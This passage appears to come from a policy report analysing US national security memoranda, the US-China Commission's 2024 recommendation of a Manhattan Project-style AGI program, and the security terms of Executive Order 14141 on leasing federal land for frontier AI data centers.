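The administration chose this approach deliberately. On the White House press call, a reporter asked whether officials wanted to turn companies' voluntary safety commitments into firm rules. One official replied that discussions with Congress were continuing and that the memorandum's emphasis was on "making commitments ourselves as a government". Executive Order 14110, which imposed a reporting requirement on developers, was still in force then, but after Trump revoked it, only the softer memorandum remained.

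Threat information is useful to a company that wants to defend itself, and the President can share it without a new statute. But sharing it doesn't address the market failure that Nevo described, because a company warned about Chinese hackers would still have to pay for an isolated network itself.

On staff vetting, the memorandum tends in the opposite direction from Aschenbrenner's position. It makes bringing skilled foreign AI workers to the United States a national security priority. It directs officials to explore narrowing the criteria that trigger an extra security check on visa applicants who work with sensitive technologies. Agencies that recruit foreign experts must still vet them appropriately, but the public text does not require labs to screen their existing employees. American AI companies depend heavily on foreign researchers, and the government generally grants security clearances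 only to citizens, so a lab that required clearances would lose some of the people the memorandum is meant to attract.

### What agencies carried out

The Commerce Department quickly set up a group to test AI models. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce on November 20, 2024, and explicitly tied it to the memorandum. Its first members included the NSA, the Energy Department and ten national laboratories. They agreed to develop evaluation methods together and to run joint risk assessments and test attacks on models. The taskforce continued under the next administration, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than 10 agencies. It is the clearest example of a lasting result from NSM-25, but it evaluates what models can do and doesn't secure the places where companies train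 them.

*Agencies Focus on National Security and AI Directives Pursuant to Executive Orders*, an update from the law firm Hunton, reports that ODNI released guidance in late 2024 on acquiring and using foundation models, the large general-purpose models that underlie many AI products. That guidance helps agencies choose what to buy. The NSA's joint guidance of May 2025 on securing AI data more closely matches the instruction to publish security advice, although the match alone doesn't prove that NSM-25 prompted it.

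The counterintelligence work is harder for outsiders to judge. NSM-25 required the main agencies to report on their work by July 21, 2025, and then every year for at least five years, but those reports went to the President and the memorandum doesn't require anyone to publish them.

As the American Institute of Physics pointed out, most of the memorandum's deadlines fell after Biden's term ended, which left much of the work to Trump's discretion. The review of intelligence priorities, for example, was due two days after Trump's inauguration.

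### Review and replacement under Trump

The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which Trump signed on his first day back, revoked the order that commissioned NSM-25 but not NSM-25 itself. It directed the national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which to rescind. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that Trump's new AI order would also require a re-evaluation. On April 2, 2025, after the 45 days had passed, WilmerHale's *Assessing Throughlines in the Trump Administration's AI Regulatory Approach* (2025) still listed NSM-25 among the Biden directives in effect. NSM-25 also outlasted Executive Order 14141, a January 2025 order on federal sites, which had cited the memorandum.

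The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump issued on June 5, 2026, "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 and its associated guidance. NSM-25 had been in effect for a little over 19 months, including fewer than three under Biden, who signed it.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) accuses NSM-25 of burdening AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and making the military dependent on single vendors. It doesn't criticize the espionage provisions. The vendor charge is hard to reconcile with the memorandum's text, which directed a procurement working group to recommend ways for inexperienced companies to compete. Agencies may still have bought from too few vendors.

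NSPM-11 is more explicit about secure computing than the document it replaced. White House officials had 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to develop a roadmap for the national security agencies' access to advanced computing. The roadmap "should include" new AI facilities with "appropriate high security requirements". The Defense and Energy Departments, ODNI and the NSA had until October 3 to develop partnerships with willing companies to help secure the companies' most advanced AI. These may include shared intelligence, joint test attacks, help with vetting staff, and better physical and cyber security at data centers. Much of this resembles Nevo's sprint, but it doesn't include the compulsory repairs or the government-owned sites for private frontier work.

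*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) treats NSPM-11 and an executive order from the same week as signs of a more cautious administration. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told Breaking Defense that he didn't see "a dramatic break" from NSM-25. The following answers to the six questions come from the public texts of the two memoranda.

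| Question | NSM-25 (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Does it cover frontier training? | Yes, in a pilot project and in security advice; no secure training site | Only through voluntary help to companies; the planned facilities are for running AI systems |
| Which attacker must be withstood? | Foreign intelligence services, with no level of capability | Adversaries in general, with no level of capability |
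| Is isolation required? | No, though some model tests are classified | Not stated; "high security" has no definition |
| Are staff vetted? | No requirement for lab staff | Agencies may help willing companies |
| What does the state fund, host or run? | Its own computing and classified test facilities | Its own high-security computing, if Congress pays |
| Is anyone bound, with money and a date? | Agencies, with dates for some tasks but no new money | Agencies, with dates for the roadmap and partnerships but no new money |

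With the change, the Commerce Department lost its earlier role. NSPM-11 is not addressed to the Commerce Secretary and does not mention CAISI. It gives the job of standardizing national security tests to ODNI and the Defense Department, acting through the NSA. CAISI can still test models that developers volunteer, but it no longer has the presidential memorandum that Biden's officials called its "formal charter".

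## The US-China Commission's Manhattan Project recommendation

On November 19, 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" program to build AGI, referring to the secret wartime effort that produced the first atomic bomb. The proposal was much bigger than what NSM-25 had called for when Biden signed it less than four weeks earlier.

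Congress created the Commission in October 2000 to monitor how trade with China affects national security and to suggest new laws, according to USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026). Michael Kuiken, a commissioner interviewed for ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, said Congress was then debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization and wanted someone to watch both China and the executive branch. Congressional leaders of both parties choose the 12 commissioners. The commissioners usually hold six hearings a year, co-chaired by a Republican and a Democrat, and then publish a report.

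The Commission's influence depends on whether members of Congress take up its ideas, so bipartisan agreement helps. *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (Cleveland, 2024) says that the commissioners approved the 2024 report unanimously and voted 10 of its 32 recommendations particularly important, including the AGI program.

### What the Commission asked for

The program comes first in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024). The list follows the order of the report's chapters, so the number alone doesn't show that the commissioners ranked it first, although MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, called it the top recommendation. The Commission wanted Congress to do three things:

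- "establish and fund" a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability
- give the executive branch broad authority, and money, for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies "and others"
- direct the Secretary of Defense to give a "DX" priority rating to items in "the artificial intelligence ecosystem".

The Commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans "across all cognitive domains" and would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Most researchers call the second condition superintelligence, so a model that only matched an ordinary professional would not have met the program's goal. MeriTalk and The Washington Times (2024) both quoted the definition with "usurp" in place of "surpass", which suggests that the Commission corrected its text after release.

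Congress funds much of the government one year at a time, and a company may hesitate to build a data center with only one year of funding assured. A multiyear contract lets an agency commit to several years of purchases and pay a cancellation charge if Congress stops the funding. In Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), Kuiken said the project "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the commissioners had left the details to the executive branch. This arrangement is closer to the joint venture that Aschenbrenner predicted than to the Army-run laboratories of the 1940s.

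The Commission did not specify a funding amount or a start date, though elsewhere in the same list it gave the Pentagon 60 days to report on Chinese military electronics and the US Trade Representative 90 days to report on trade with Mexico and Canada.

The historical comparison also leaves the size of the budget unclear. The Congressional Research Service has estimated that the Manhattan Project cost about $22 billion in 2008 prices. Adjusted for inflation since then, that is about a tenth of what the large cloud companies expected to spend on infrastructure in 2025. But in its peak year the project took about 0.4 percent of national output, and the same share of today's economy would be more than $100 billion.

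### How a DX rating moves an order ahead of others

The Defense Priorities and Allocations System lets the government place rated orders, which American suppliers must prioritize over unrated ones. It is based on the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law that Biden also used to impose a reporting requirement on AI developers. The Commerce Department writes the rules, and the Defense Department places most rated orders.

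There are two ratings, DO and DX. The Pentagon uses DO for most of its purchases. The Secretary of Defense or the deputy secretary reserves DX for a few programs of the highest national priority, such as nuclear missile submarines. In 2007 the Pentagon gave a DX rating to the mine-resistant trucks that troops urgently needed in Iraq.

A DX order works as follows:

1. The buyer writes the rating on the order, with a code for the program, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the order is rated.
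2. The supplier has ten working days to accept or reject it. A supplier that normally sells the item must accept, except in a few cases, such as a buyer who refuses its usual terms. Being busy with ordinary customers is not an excuse.
3. If the supplier can't meet the date even by moving other work, it must offer the earliest date it can.
4. The supplier rearranges its schedule as far as necessary. DX orders go before DO orders, and DO orders go before everything else. If two DX orders conflict, the one with the earlier delivery date goes first.
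5. The supplier puts the same rating on its own orders for the parts it needs, and its suppliers do the same, so the priority travels down the supply chain.

Suppose a factory makes ten large transformers a month and has promised three to a Navy shipyard under a DO rating and seven to electric utilities. A DX order arrives for eight, due the same month. The factory builds those eight first and gives the remaining two to the Navy, which waits for its third. The utilities get none that month. They can't win damages for the delay, because the act protects a supplier that follows the rules. Willfully breaking them can bring a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison.

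A DX rating brings no funding, although MeriTalk reported that it would give AI programs "top funding and resources". It also does not increase factory output, so every DX order delays someone else's. If the Pentagon gave the rating to everything in "the artificial intelligence ecosystem", most of the rated orders would compete with each other.

The rating also has no legal force abroad. TSMC, which manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, does most of that work in Taiwan. A DX rating would therefore do more for transformers, cooling equipment and construction in the United States than for the chips, which are the most important component.

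### No security program

None of the Commission's 32 recommendations calls for isolated networks, security clearances for AI researchers or protection of model weights. The closest is the fifth, a ban on giving China-based investors board seats or information rights at American companies in strategic technologies. The Commission argued that the ban would reduce corporate espionage. It would keep these investors from using their stakes to get a lab's secrets, but it wouldn't stop a hacker or an employee working for a foreign service.

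The commissioners proposed detailed protections in other recommendations but attached no comparable condition to the program meant to produce AI smarter than any human. Their next recommendation, on biotechnology, called for prior government approval and continuing oversight of Chinese involvement in companies operating in the United States, and listed the kinds of work to include. They also wanted an investigation into the reliability of safety certificates for consumer products and medical devices.

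The President could have met every request in the recommendation by spending the money at existing commercial data centers with their existing security. The words "Manhattan Project-like" arguably imply more security, since the original had closed sites, armed guards and Army counterintelligence officers, although Soviet agents still got the bomb's design out of Los Alamos. The executive branch could also have written SL5 into the contracts that Kuiken described.

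The Commission adopted the scale and urgency of the advocates' proposals but not the security program that Aschenbrenner and, later, the Harrises treated as a precondition. By the Harrises' reasoning, public money without better security could also speed up China's program. A DX rating wouldn't fix this, because it can give an order for servers priority without requiring anyone to check the management chips inside them.

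| Question | The Commission's recommendation (2024) |
|---|---|
| Does it cover frontier training? | Yes, this is its main purpose |
| Which attacker must be withstood? | None named |
| Is isolation required? | No |
| Are staff vetted? | No requirement |
| What does the state fund, host or run? | A program to acquire AGI, through contracts with companies |
| Is anyone bound, with money and a date? | No; Congress would have to pass a law and choose the sum |

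### The Trump allies' draft order

People close to Donald Trump were already using the Manhattan Project label. In July 2024, about six weeks after Aschenbrenner's essay, the Washington Post reported that allies of Trump, then a candidate, had drafted an executive order on AI. The order would have started a series of "Manhattan Projects" to develop military technology and an immediate review of "burdensome" regulations. The Post linked the draft to the America First Policy Institute, a think tank whose leaders included Trump's former economic adviser Larry Kudlow.

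Unlike the Commission, the drafters included security, proposing "industry-led" agencies to evaluate AI models and protect AI systems from foreign adversaries. But the reported text set no level of protection, and putting industry in charge of the agencies is almost the opposite of what Aschenbrenner wanted. The plural "Projects" also suggests a set of weapons programs rather than a single race to AGI.

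Trump's campaign said that outside groups did not speak for it. The AI order he signed in January 2025 directed officials to write an action plan and review what remained of Biden's AI policy, but it included no Manhattan Projects. His November 2025 order on the Energy Department's Genesis Mission did draw a comparison to the Manhattan Project.

### The evidence that China was racing

The 2024 report described the United States and China as "neck and neck", with the leader varying by technology, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. This judgment covers emerging technologies in general and doesn't establish how close China was to AGI or whether its government was trying to build it.

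The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *China Hawks Are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024) that the Commission had not produced evidence of a Chinese state effort to reach AGI, and that Americans who act as though a race is under way may start one.

Two commissioners defended the recommendation in public. Jacob Helberg, who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that the countries that first exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. Kuiken told Axios that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that it was critical for the United States to get there first. He also brought up the space race and the Apollo program.

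Neither response answers Lovely's objection. Helberg's point would be a reason for the United States to want AGI first even if China had no AGI program. But the less China is trying to build AGI, the less reason the United States has to race, since it could take longer and build more safely with little risk of coming second. The Manhattan Project illustrates the problem. Fear of a German bomb drove it, but the work continued even after Allied investigators had found, by late 1944, that Germany was nowhere near building one.

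Later evidence mostly supports Lovely. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to put AI to use (Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*). USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the Commission's research staff, repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but is about a different kind of competition. It warns that China's factories generate industrial data as they adopt AI, and that limits on training chips may not stop China from using that data to gain an advantage.

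None of this rules out a Chinese push for AGI. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, openly pursue it, and Beijing could decide to back them on a much larger scale, perhaps in response to an American program.

### Whether a national project would provoke China

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that an AGI Manhattan Project would make the United States less safe. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI.

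"Superintelligence Strategy" shares the Commission's belief that whoever first controls a superintelligence might dominate everyone else. But it argues that China would understand this too and would act to stop a US project. Satellites could spot a data center large enough for the work. China could begin with espionage, then covertly corrupt training runs, then launch cyberattacks on the data centers or their power supply, and as a last resort bomb them. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. It predicts that the standoff will discourage any state from seeking sole control of superintelligence, and recommends that Washington keep it stable rather than try to escape it.

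Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman had reached a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap*, published around the turn of 2025. They argued that the case for racing defeats itself. There is much less reason to race unless superintelligence would bring decisive military power, but that prospect would also give a country about to lose the race a strong reason to start a war.

The Harrises answer that a private race would provoke China anyway. This is partly right, since a Microsoft cluster looks much the same from space as an Energy Department one. But China can't be sure what a company intends to do with its cluster, whereas a law funding a race to AGI would leave little doubt about the government's aim.

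*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a 2025 commentary by RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, questions whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Bombing a data center on American soil would be an act of war, and a government might not risk war over a technology whose effects nobody can predict. It might also misjudge its rival's progress, since satellite images can show how many buildings the rival has but not whether it has made a breakthrough in training methods. These doubts weaken the argument that a project would certainly fail, but they are less reassuring about the chance of war, because a government that overestimates its ability to sabotage a rival may still try.

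Neither the Commission nor most of its critics discussed how better security could give China more reason to sabotage an American project. While China can steal American models, it has less need to destroy the places that make them. Protecting the project at SL5 would rule out theft, the easier option, and leave a frightened rival to choose between falling behind and sabotage. The weights still need protection, since criminals and terrorists could steal them too. But the risk of sabotage suggests that a government planning a very secure project should also plan how to reassure China about the project's purpose.

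### What Congress and the Commission did next

On the day the report was released, House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress would "continue to use" the Commission's conclusions and recommendations to combat China (Fang, 2024, *Bipartisan Panel Urges Congress to Revoke China's Trade Privileges*). He didn't commit to the AGI program. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted in *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations* that Congress often doesn't act on the Commission's proposals.

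Congress didn't act on this proposal either. Two years later, it had neither established the program nor ordered a DX rating for AI. The December 2025 defense act directed the Pentagon to set up a committee to study advanced AI, including AGI, rather than to fund its development.

The Commission moved on to other subjects in 2025. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) begins with a proposal to merge the offices that enforce export controls and sanctions into one agency. The large technology program that drew attention that year was a new national initiative for quantum computing, as Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) reported. The commissioners still named AI alongside quantum technology as a field in which the United States had to lead.

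In 2024 the Commission wanted America to reach AGI before China. Its 2026 report, released on November 18, contains 30 recommendations. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarizes the main ones and mentions no AGI program. The Commission recommended requiring independent security assessments and time-limited permits before anyone could use Chinese open-weight models (models with published weights) in critical infrastructure, national security work or systems with sensitive personal data.

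Another 2026 proposal would require companies that export advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales don't use up manufacturing capacity the United States needs, including capacity for high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. Like a DX rating, this would give American buyers priority, but it would apply to all of them rather than to a single government project.

The Commission had also become more confident about the American lead, at least in hardware. It found that China still had significantly less computing power, mainly because of US export controls, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. This lead makes a crash program harder to justify, but it also gives China more reason to steal finished models.

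The Commission doesn't seem to have formally withdrawn its 2024 recommendation, but the next Congress is unlikely to revive it. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, was written after the November midterm elections and predicts that the new Democratic majorities will push for laws on data centers, model safety and cybersecurity. The firm sees bipartisan support emerging for measures ranging from mandatory kill switches to a ban on superintelligence.

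## Security terms in the January 2025 order on federal sites

On January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141. It directed the Defense and Energy Departments to lease land to companies that would build frontier data centers at their own expense, and to write security duties into the leases. Eight weeks earlier, the Commission had wanted nearly the opposite, with the government paying for a race to AGI and attaching no security conditions. The order came closer than any earlier official document to the advocates' idea of hosting frontier computing on federal sites.

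The law firm Foley & Lardner found the order much more detailed than a typical executive order. It fills 21 pages of the Federal Register, many of them about electricity. Tarun Chhabra, a White House national security official, expected leading developers to want training sites of up to five gigawatts by around 2028, according to Fortune (2025). He said that building them in the United States would keep adversaries from accessing powerful AI. Building a site domestically makes it harder for a foreign government to seize or inspect, but does little to protect it from hacking.

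### What counted as a frontier site and as lab security

The order's definition of a frontier AI data center changes with the state of the art, whereas the reporting rule in Biden's 2023 order on AI used a fixed threshold of 10^26 calculations. The 2025 definition also depends on what a site can produce, so a tenant that used a powerful enough cluster only to run finished models would still have had a frontier data center and the duties that came with it.

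The order also defines "lab-security measures" as steps to detect, prevent or mitigate threats to a data center's operation or to the integrity of the information and other assets stored there, or to stop unauthorized access to them. This definition covers sabotage and tampering as well as theft, so it is broader than RAND's scale.

Despite its name, the term covers only data centers and what they store. It doesn't cover a training method that a researcher has memorized or keeps on a server at the company's headquarters. The definition also sets no minimum level of security, so any step to prevent a physical threat counts, including a padlock.

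### A developer's path to an Energy Department site

The order set out these dates for projects such as a one-gigawatt data center beside an Energy Department laboratory, where an AI company would train its next model.

| Date | What was supposed to happen | Security duty |
|---|---|---|
| February 28, 2025 | Energy identifies at least three sites, "if possible" | None yet for the company |
| March 31, 2025 | Energy opens a competition, which closes within 30 days | The company submits a plan of lab-security measures |
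| June 30, 2025 | Energy announces winners and completes its framework for leases | Officials consider security when choosing; the framework sets the security terms |
| End of 2025 | Agencies aim to finish the permits | None added |
| January 1, 2026 | Target for starting construction | The security standards in the lease apply |
| January 14, 2026 | Deadline for Defense Department rules on protecting hardware, which Energy must match where the law allows | Stricter safeguards, with penalties |
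| December 31, 2027 | Target for running at full capacity | All lease duties apply, including recurring assessments of the company's models |

The plan due in spring 2025 under section 4(e) had to include "personnel and material access requirements", meaning rules about who and what could enter. The company also had to describe the frontier training it intended to do, so Energy officials would have known early what the site needed to protect.

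But the company would have proposed the access rules itself. The order set no minimum, so it could have offered background checks and searches at the door, or just badges. It would have had at most 30 days to write these rules, along with plans for financing, construction, labor and eventual demolition. It might also have had to write them all before seeing the lease terms, which the Energy Department didn't have to settle until June 30.

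Under section 4(g)(iv), officials then had to consider the applicant's proposed safety and security measures and its ability to carry them out. This was one of 16 criteria, and Biden did not specify how much each should count. Another criterion was the applicant's plan for commercializing what it developed at the site, including model weights. A company that planned to keep its best model on an isolated network might have done well on security but badly on commercialization.

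The Secretaries also had to choose at least one consortium of small or medium-sized organizations, if a qualified one applied. That was good for competition, but such a group would probably have had fewer security specialists than Google or Microsoft.

On June 30, a winner would have received only the chance to apply for the permits and the lease.

### Security terms in the lease

Section 4(h) lists ten terms for the leases, four of which concern security. Term (iv) required the tenant to follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security to protect equipment, systems, data and other property, "including AI model weights". National Security Memorandum 25 had offered companies advice about protecting their models. A signed lease would have let the government enforce similar advice as a contractual obligation.

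Term (iv) covers property developed at the site as well as property stored there. Read literally, it means the standards would still have applied to the weights of a model developed at the site after the company copied them to another data center to serve customers. A company's lawyers would surely have argued for a narrower reading, and the people drafting the lease would have had to settle the point.

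The Commerce Department, acting through NIST and its AI Safety Institute, had to choose the standards from those already "available". In January 2025, SL5 had no recognized standard, only RAND's list of measures. NIST's July 2024 advice on secure software development for generative AI included a practice for protecting model weights, but it did not explain how to design a building that could resist a foreign intelligence service.

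Officials could also have applied the government's stricter rules for classified rooms and computers, and the order gave the Director of National Intelligence a consulting role. The text would have permitted a lease that required an air gap or one that required only ordinary commercial security.

The order also required the AI Safety Institute to develop new security guidelines for training and operating frontier AI. These guidelines might have filled the gap, but the order set no deadline for them. NIST published draft guidance on AI data centers 18 months later, when the order was no longer in force.

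Term (v) required owners and operators of frontier data centers to sign a memorandum of understanding with the institute for joint research and tests of models at the site. The tests would have checked the models for national security and other significant risks. A developer could decline testing under NSM-25, but declining here would have meant losing the site. The term didn't specify whether testing had to come before release, or what would happen if a model proved dangerous.

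The requirement to sign the memorandum also might not have covered every AI developer using the sites. AI developers often rent computing power from a cloud company that owns the building. The order defines the "non-Federal parties" as companies that contract with the two departments, so if a cloud company held the lease, a developer renting from it might not have been one. The cloud company could have signed the memorandum without having the right to hand over the developer's model. The departments could have closed this gap by requiring the leaseholder to impose the same duties on its customers.

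Term (vi) required tenants to report who financed the site and the models running there, as far as officials needed this to judge national security risks. Tenants also had to limit the involvement of any person, or any person's money, when the Secretary of Defense or Energy thought this appropriate for national security.

The words "any person" cover more than investors. They appear to let a Secretary bar a particular supplier, contractor or employee from the work, which is a stronger power over staffing than NSM-25 contained. But officials would have needed a reason to suspect the person first. The term didn't require anyone to screen the whole staff, so a spy with a clean record could have gone unnoticed.

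Term (vii) required tenants to take part in regular assessments of their models' implications for national security and, where appropriate, to commit to giving agencies access for national security work on terms at least as good as market rates. This would have given the government a supplier without making the weights more secure, and any copy an agency installed for itself would also have needed guarding.

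The Secretaries had to require all ten terms only as far as their legal powers allowed and as was consistent with national defense, national security or the public interest, "as appropriate". A Secretary who thought a strict security term would drive away every bidder could have argued that the public interest called for a milder one.

### Rules for protecting hardware

Section 4(i) is firmer, requiring the Secretary of Defense to issue regulations within a year with "heightened safeguards" for computing hardware on the department's frontier AI sites. The regulations had to include penalties, and the Secretary had to review them at least once a year. The Secretary of Energy had to impose substantively the same requirements "to the extent authorized by law".

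The regulations also had to draw on the high-impact standards of the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), through which the government approves cloud services. FedRAMP uses that category for unclassified systems whose failure could do severe or catastrophic harm. The category's demanding controls include screening staff before they get access, but they don't generally require security clearances, and a cloud service can meet them while connected to the internet.

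Construction was supposed to start by January 1, 2026, but the Defense Department could have published the security rules as late as January 14. A developer might therefore have poured the foundations before learning how it had to protect the hardware. Some protections, such as shielding against stray signals or separate rooms for the most sensitive machines, are much cheaper to include in the original design than to add afterwards.

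The order also seems hastily drafted. Section 4(i) describes the rules as building on requirements established under section 4(g)(iv), but 4(g)(iv) is the selection criterion. The drafters almost certainly meant 4(h)(iv), which contains the requirements.

### Isolation and clearances in the rest of the order

The order does not require an air gap, a SCIF or a security clearance. It uses the word "cleared" several times, but to describe land that a Secretary has found legally available for lease.

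Some provisions would have made isolation harder. The order listed ten features that the departments should look for in a site, including ready access to high-capacity telecommunications networks. None of the ten concerned how easily guards could defend the site. The only one that mentioned national security was that a data center would not interfere with another security mission there.

Term (viii) of the lease required tenants to plan for offering spare computing power to startups and small firms. Outside customers would then have run their own software in the same data center as a frontier model. A careful operator can separate customers' work from the training cluster, but a fully isolated site would have trouble serving outside customers.

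The order did more about supply chains. Tenants had to buy an appropriate share of advanced chips made in the United States, as far as practicable, or work towards being able to use them. The Commerce Secretary had 180 days to report on supply chain risks to the data center industry, including risks in its electronics. The report could have covered components like the server management chips that later worried the Harrises, but the instruction doesn't specifically mention spying or hidden flaws. The chip requirement was largely industrial policy, and a chip made in the United States can still be mounted on a circuit board made abroad.

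### Who would have paid, and for how much computing

The White House summary of the order said companies would build, own and operate the data centers "all at private expense". They also had to pay fair market value for the land and cover the cost of the government's environmental reviews. Agencies were to study whether existing loan programs could help, but there was no new money for security.

The order did not fix much of the market failure that Nevo later described, and the main compensation it offered developers was land and faster permits. Its terms also required enough new clean power to match the data center's electricity use hour by hour, which raised the cost of a federal site. Developers could avoid all of these terms, including the security ones, by building on private land.

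At least one group of companies was already doing so. A week after Biden signed the order, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle joined President Trump to announce Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said that ten buildings of half a million square feet each were already under construction in Texas (Trump 2025, *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters*). Trump promised to help the companies get electricity through emergency declarations. That made federal sites less attractive, because power was one of the main things they offered.

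The federal program was also fairly small compared with what officials expected the industry to need. If each department had found the minimum of three sites and each site had held one gigawatt, the total would have been six gigawatts, compared with Chhabra's estimate of five gigawatts for a single large training site.

| Question | Executive Order 14141 (2025) |
|---|---|
| Does it cover frontier training? | Yes, on leased Defense and Energy Department sites |
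| Which attacker must be withstood? | "Adversaries" in general, with no level of capability |
| Is isolation required? | No |
| Are staff vetted? | Applicants propose access rules and officials can exclude individuals; no clearances |
| What does the state fund, host or run? | It hosts the sites; companies pay for, own and run the data centers |
| Is anyone bound, with money and a date? | Agencies, with dates; tenants once they sign a lease; no new money |

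### Reactions in early 2025

Commentators paid more attention to energy than to espionage. Roll Call's *Biden opens federal land for AI development* (2025) noted that the order mentions "clean power" a dozen times and resembles climate policies that Trump had promised to revoke. Just Security, a legal and policy journal, expected the emphasis on geothermal and nuclear power to last.

*Biden's Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in AI Infrastructure* (2025), by the law firm Winston & Strawn, lists security first among the obligations that private companies would face. It treats security as a compliance duty, like domestic sourcing, labor standards and community engagement. That is natural for a law firm advising clients, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether the measures would prevent espionage.

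Industry publications were mostly positive. Data Center Frontier, in *President Biden's Executive Order on AI Data Center Construction*, called the order a transformative moment "if implemented", and thought carrying it out would be the challenge. ISE Magazine's *Before Leaving, Biden Signs Executive Order Advancing AI Infrastructure* reported praise from the Fiber Broadband Association, whose members would benefit from new data centers that need fast connections.

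Will LaRivee of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argued that Trump should keep the order. He welcomed the duty to work with the AI Safety Institute, though he thought the new administration might reduce the order's focus on AI safety and on some forms of clean energy. He overstated how firm the timeline was, writing that each department "must" identify three sites and that the winners "must" begin construction by January 1, 2026. In the order, the three sites are required only "if possible" and the construction date is a target.

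The Institute for Progress (IFP), which advocated tighter security, kept asking for a stronger bargain. Its submission to the federal government, IFP (2025), called for special zones that would make "nation-state-grade" security a sensible commercial decision for AI firms. IFP had originally proposed that the government help finance new power plants and speed up permits in return for security commitments. Biden's order offered a similar exchange, but it gave tenants less help and didn't require security against nation-states.

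### From Trump's support to revocation

Trump revoked dozens of Biden's orders as soon as he took office, but not this one. At the Stargate event on January 21, a reporter asked whether he would rescind the order that opened federal land to data centers. "No, I wouldn't do that," Trump replied, adding that it sounded like something he would like. Three days later, WUFT's *Trump has tossed a lot of Biden policies* (2025) described it as the rare Biden measure that he wanted to keep. The reporter had mentioned only land and energy, so Trump's answer is not evidence of what he thought of the security terms.

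The Energy Department then took up the idea of leasing sites. On April 7, a week after the deadline for opening a competition, it published its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025). The request listed 16 possible sites, many more than the minimum of three. The department aimed for construction to begin by the end of 2025 and operation by the end of 2027, much like Biden's timetable. It cited Trump's AI order of January 23 as the policy basis for the request, but the law firm Perkins Coie judged the request "largely consistent" with Biden's order too.

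The request was expressly not a solicitation, so companies could express interest without submitting a security plan. The department raised security mainly in one question, about what challenges, including physical security and cybersecurity, might arise from putting AI infrastructure on its sites. It also asked what purpose a data center would serve, whereas Biden's order would have required applicants to describe the frontier training they planned.

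Some of Biden's lease terms were still recognizable. The Department of Energy said a lease could make the company responsible for all construction and operating costs, including power grid upgrades. Its discussion of possible lease terms did not mention security standards, model tests or limits on investors.

The 16 sites also show that a building on a federal site isn't necessarily guarded. They included Los Alamos and Pantex, two of the most sensitive places in the nuclear weapons program. At the National Energy Technology Laboratory, the land on offer was mostly inside a secure campus. At Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, it was an undeveloped field at the edge of the property, next to a business park. At the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, the land had belonged to the city of Richland rather than the federal government since 2015.

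Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, six months after saying he would not. The Energy Department had not yet opened a competition for its sites, so no applicant had to submit the plan required by section 4(e). The deadline for the hardware rules was almost six months away.

The administration gave a reason unrelated to security. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), Biden's order would have burdened projects with "pages of DEI and climate requirements" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion). The complaint about climate is accurate, since the clean power rules were long and probably expensive, but the complaint about DEI is much harder to match to the text. The order included labor standards, consultation with communities and tribes, and help for small firms. It set no diversity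 requirements for hiring, and the word "diversity" appears in a passage about the geology of geothermal zones.

Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, repeated the administration's description and told clients that the revocation removed these additional obligations from projects on federal land. The revocation also removed the security obligations. Trump could have removed the clean power and labor terms and kept the four security terms, because those four do not depend on where the electricity comes from. He kept the policy of offering federal land, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive orders on AI exports and data centers* (2025).

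The slow start made the revocation more complete, because the Energy Department had no leases under the order that would have kept Biden's security terms in force.

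## Federal land leases after the January 2025 order was revoked

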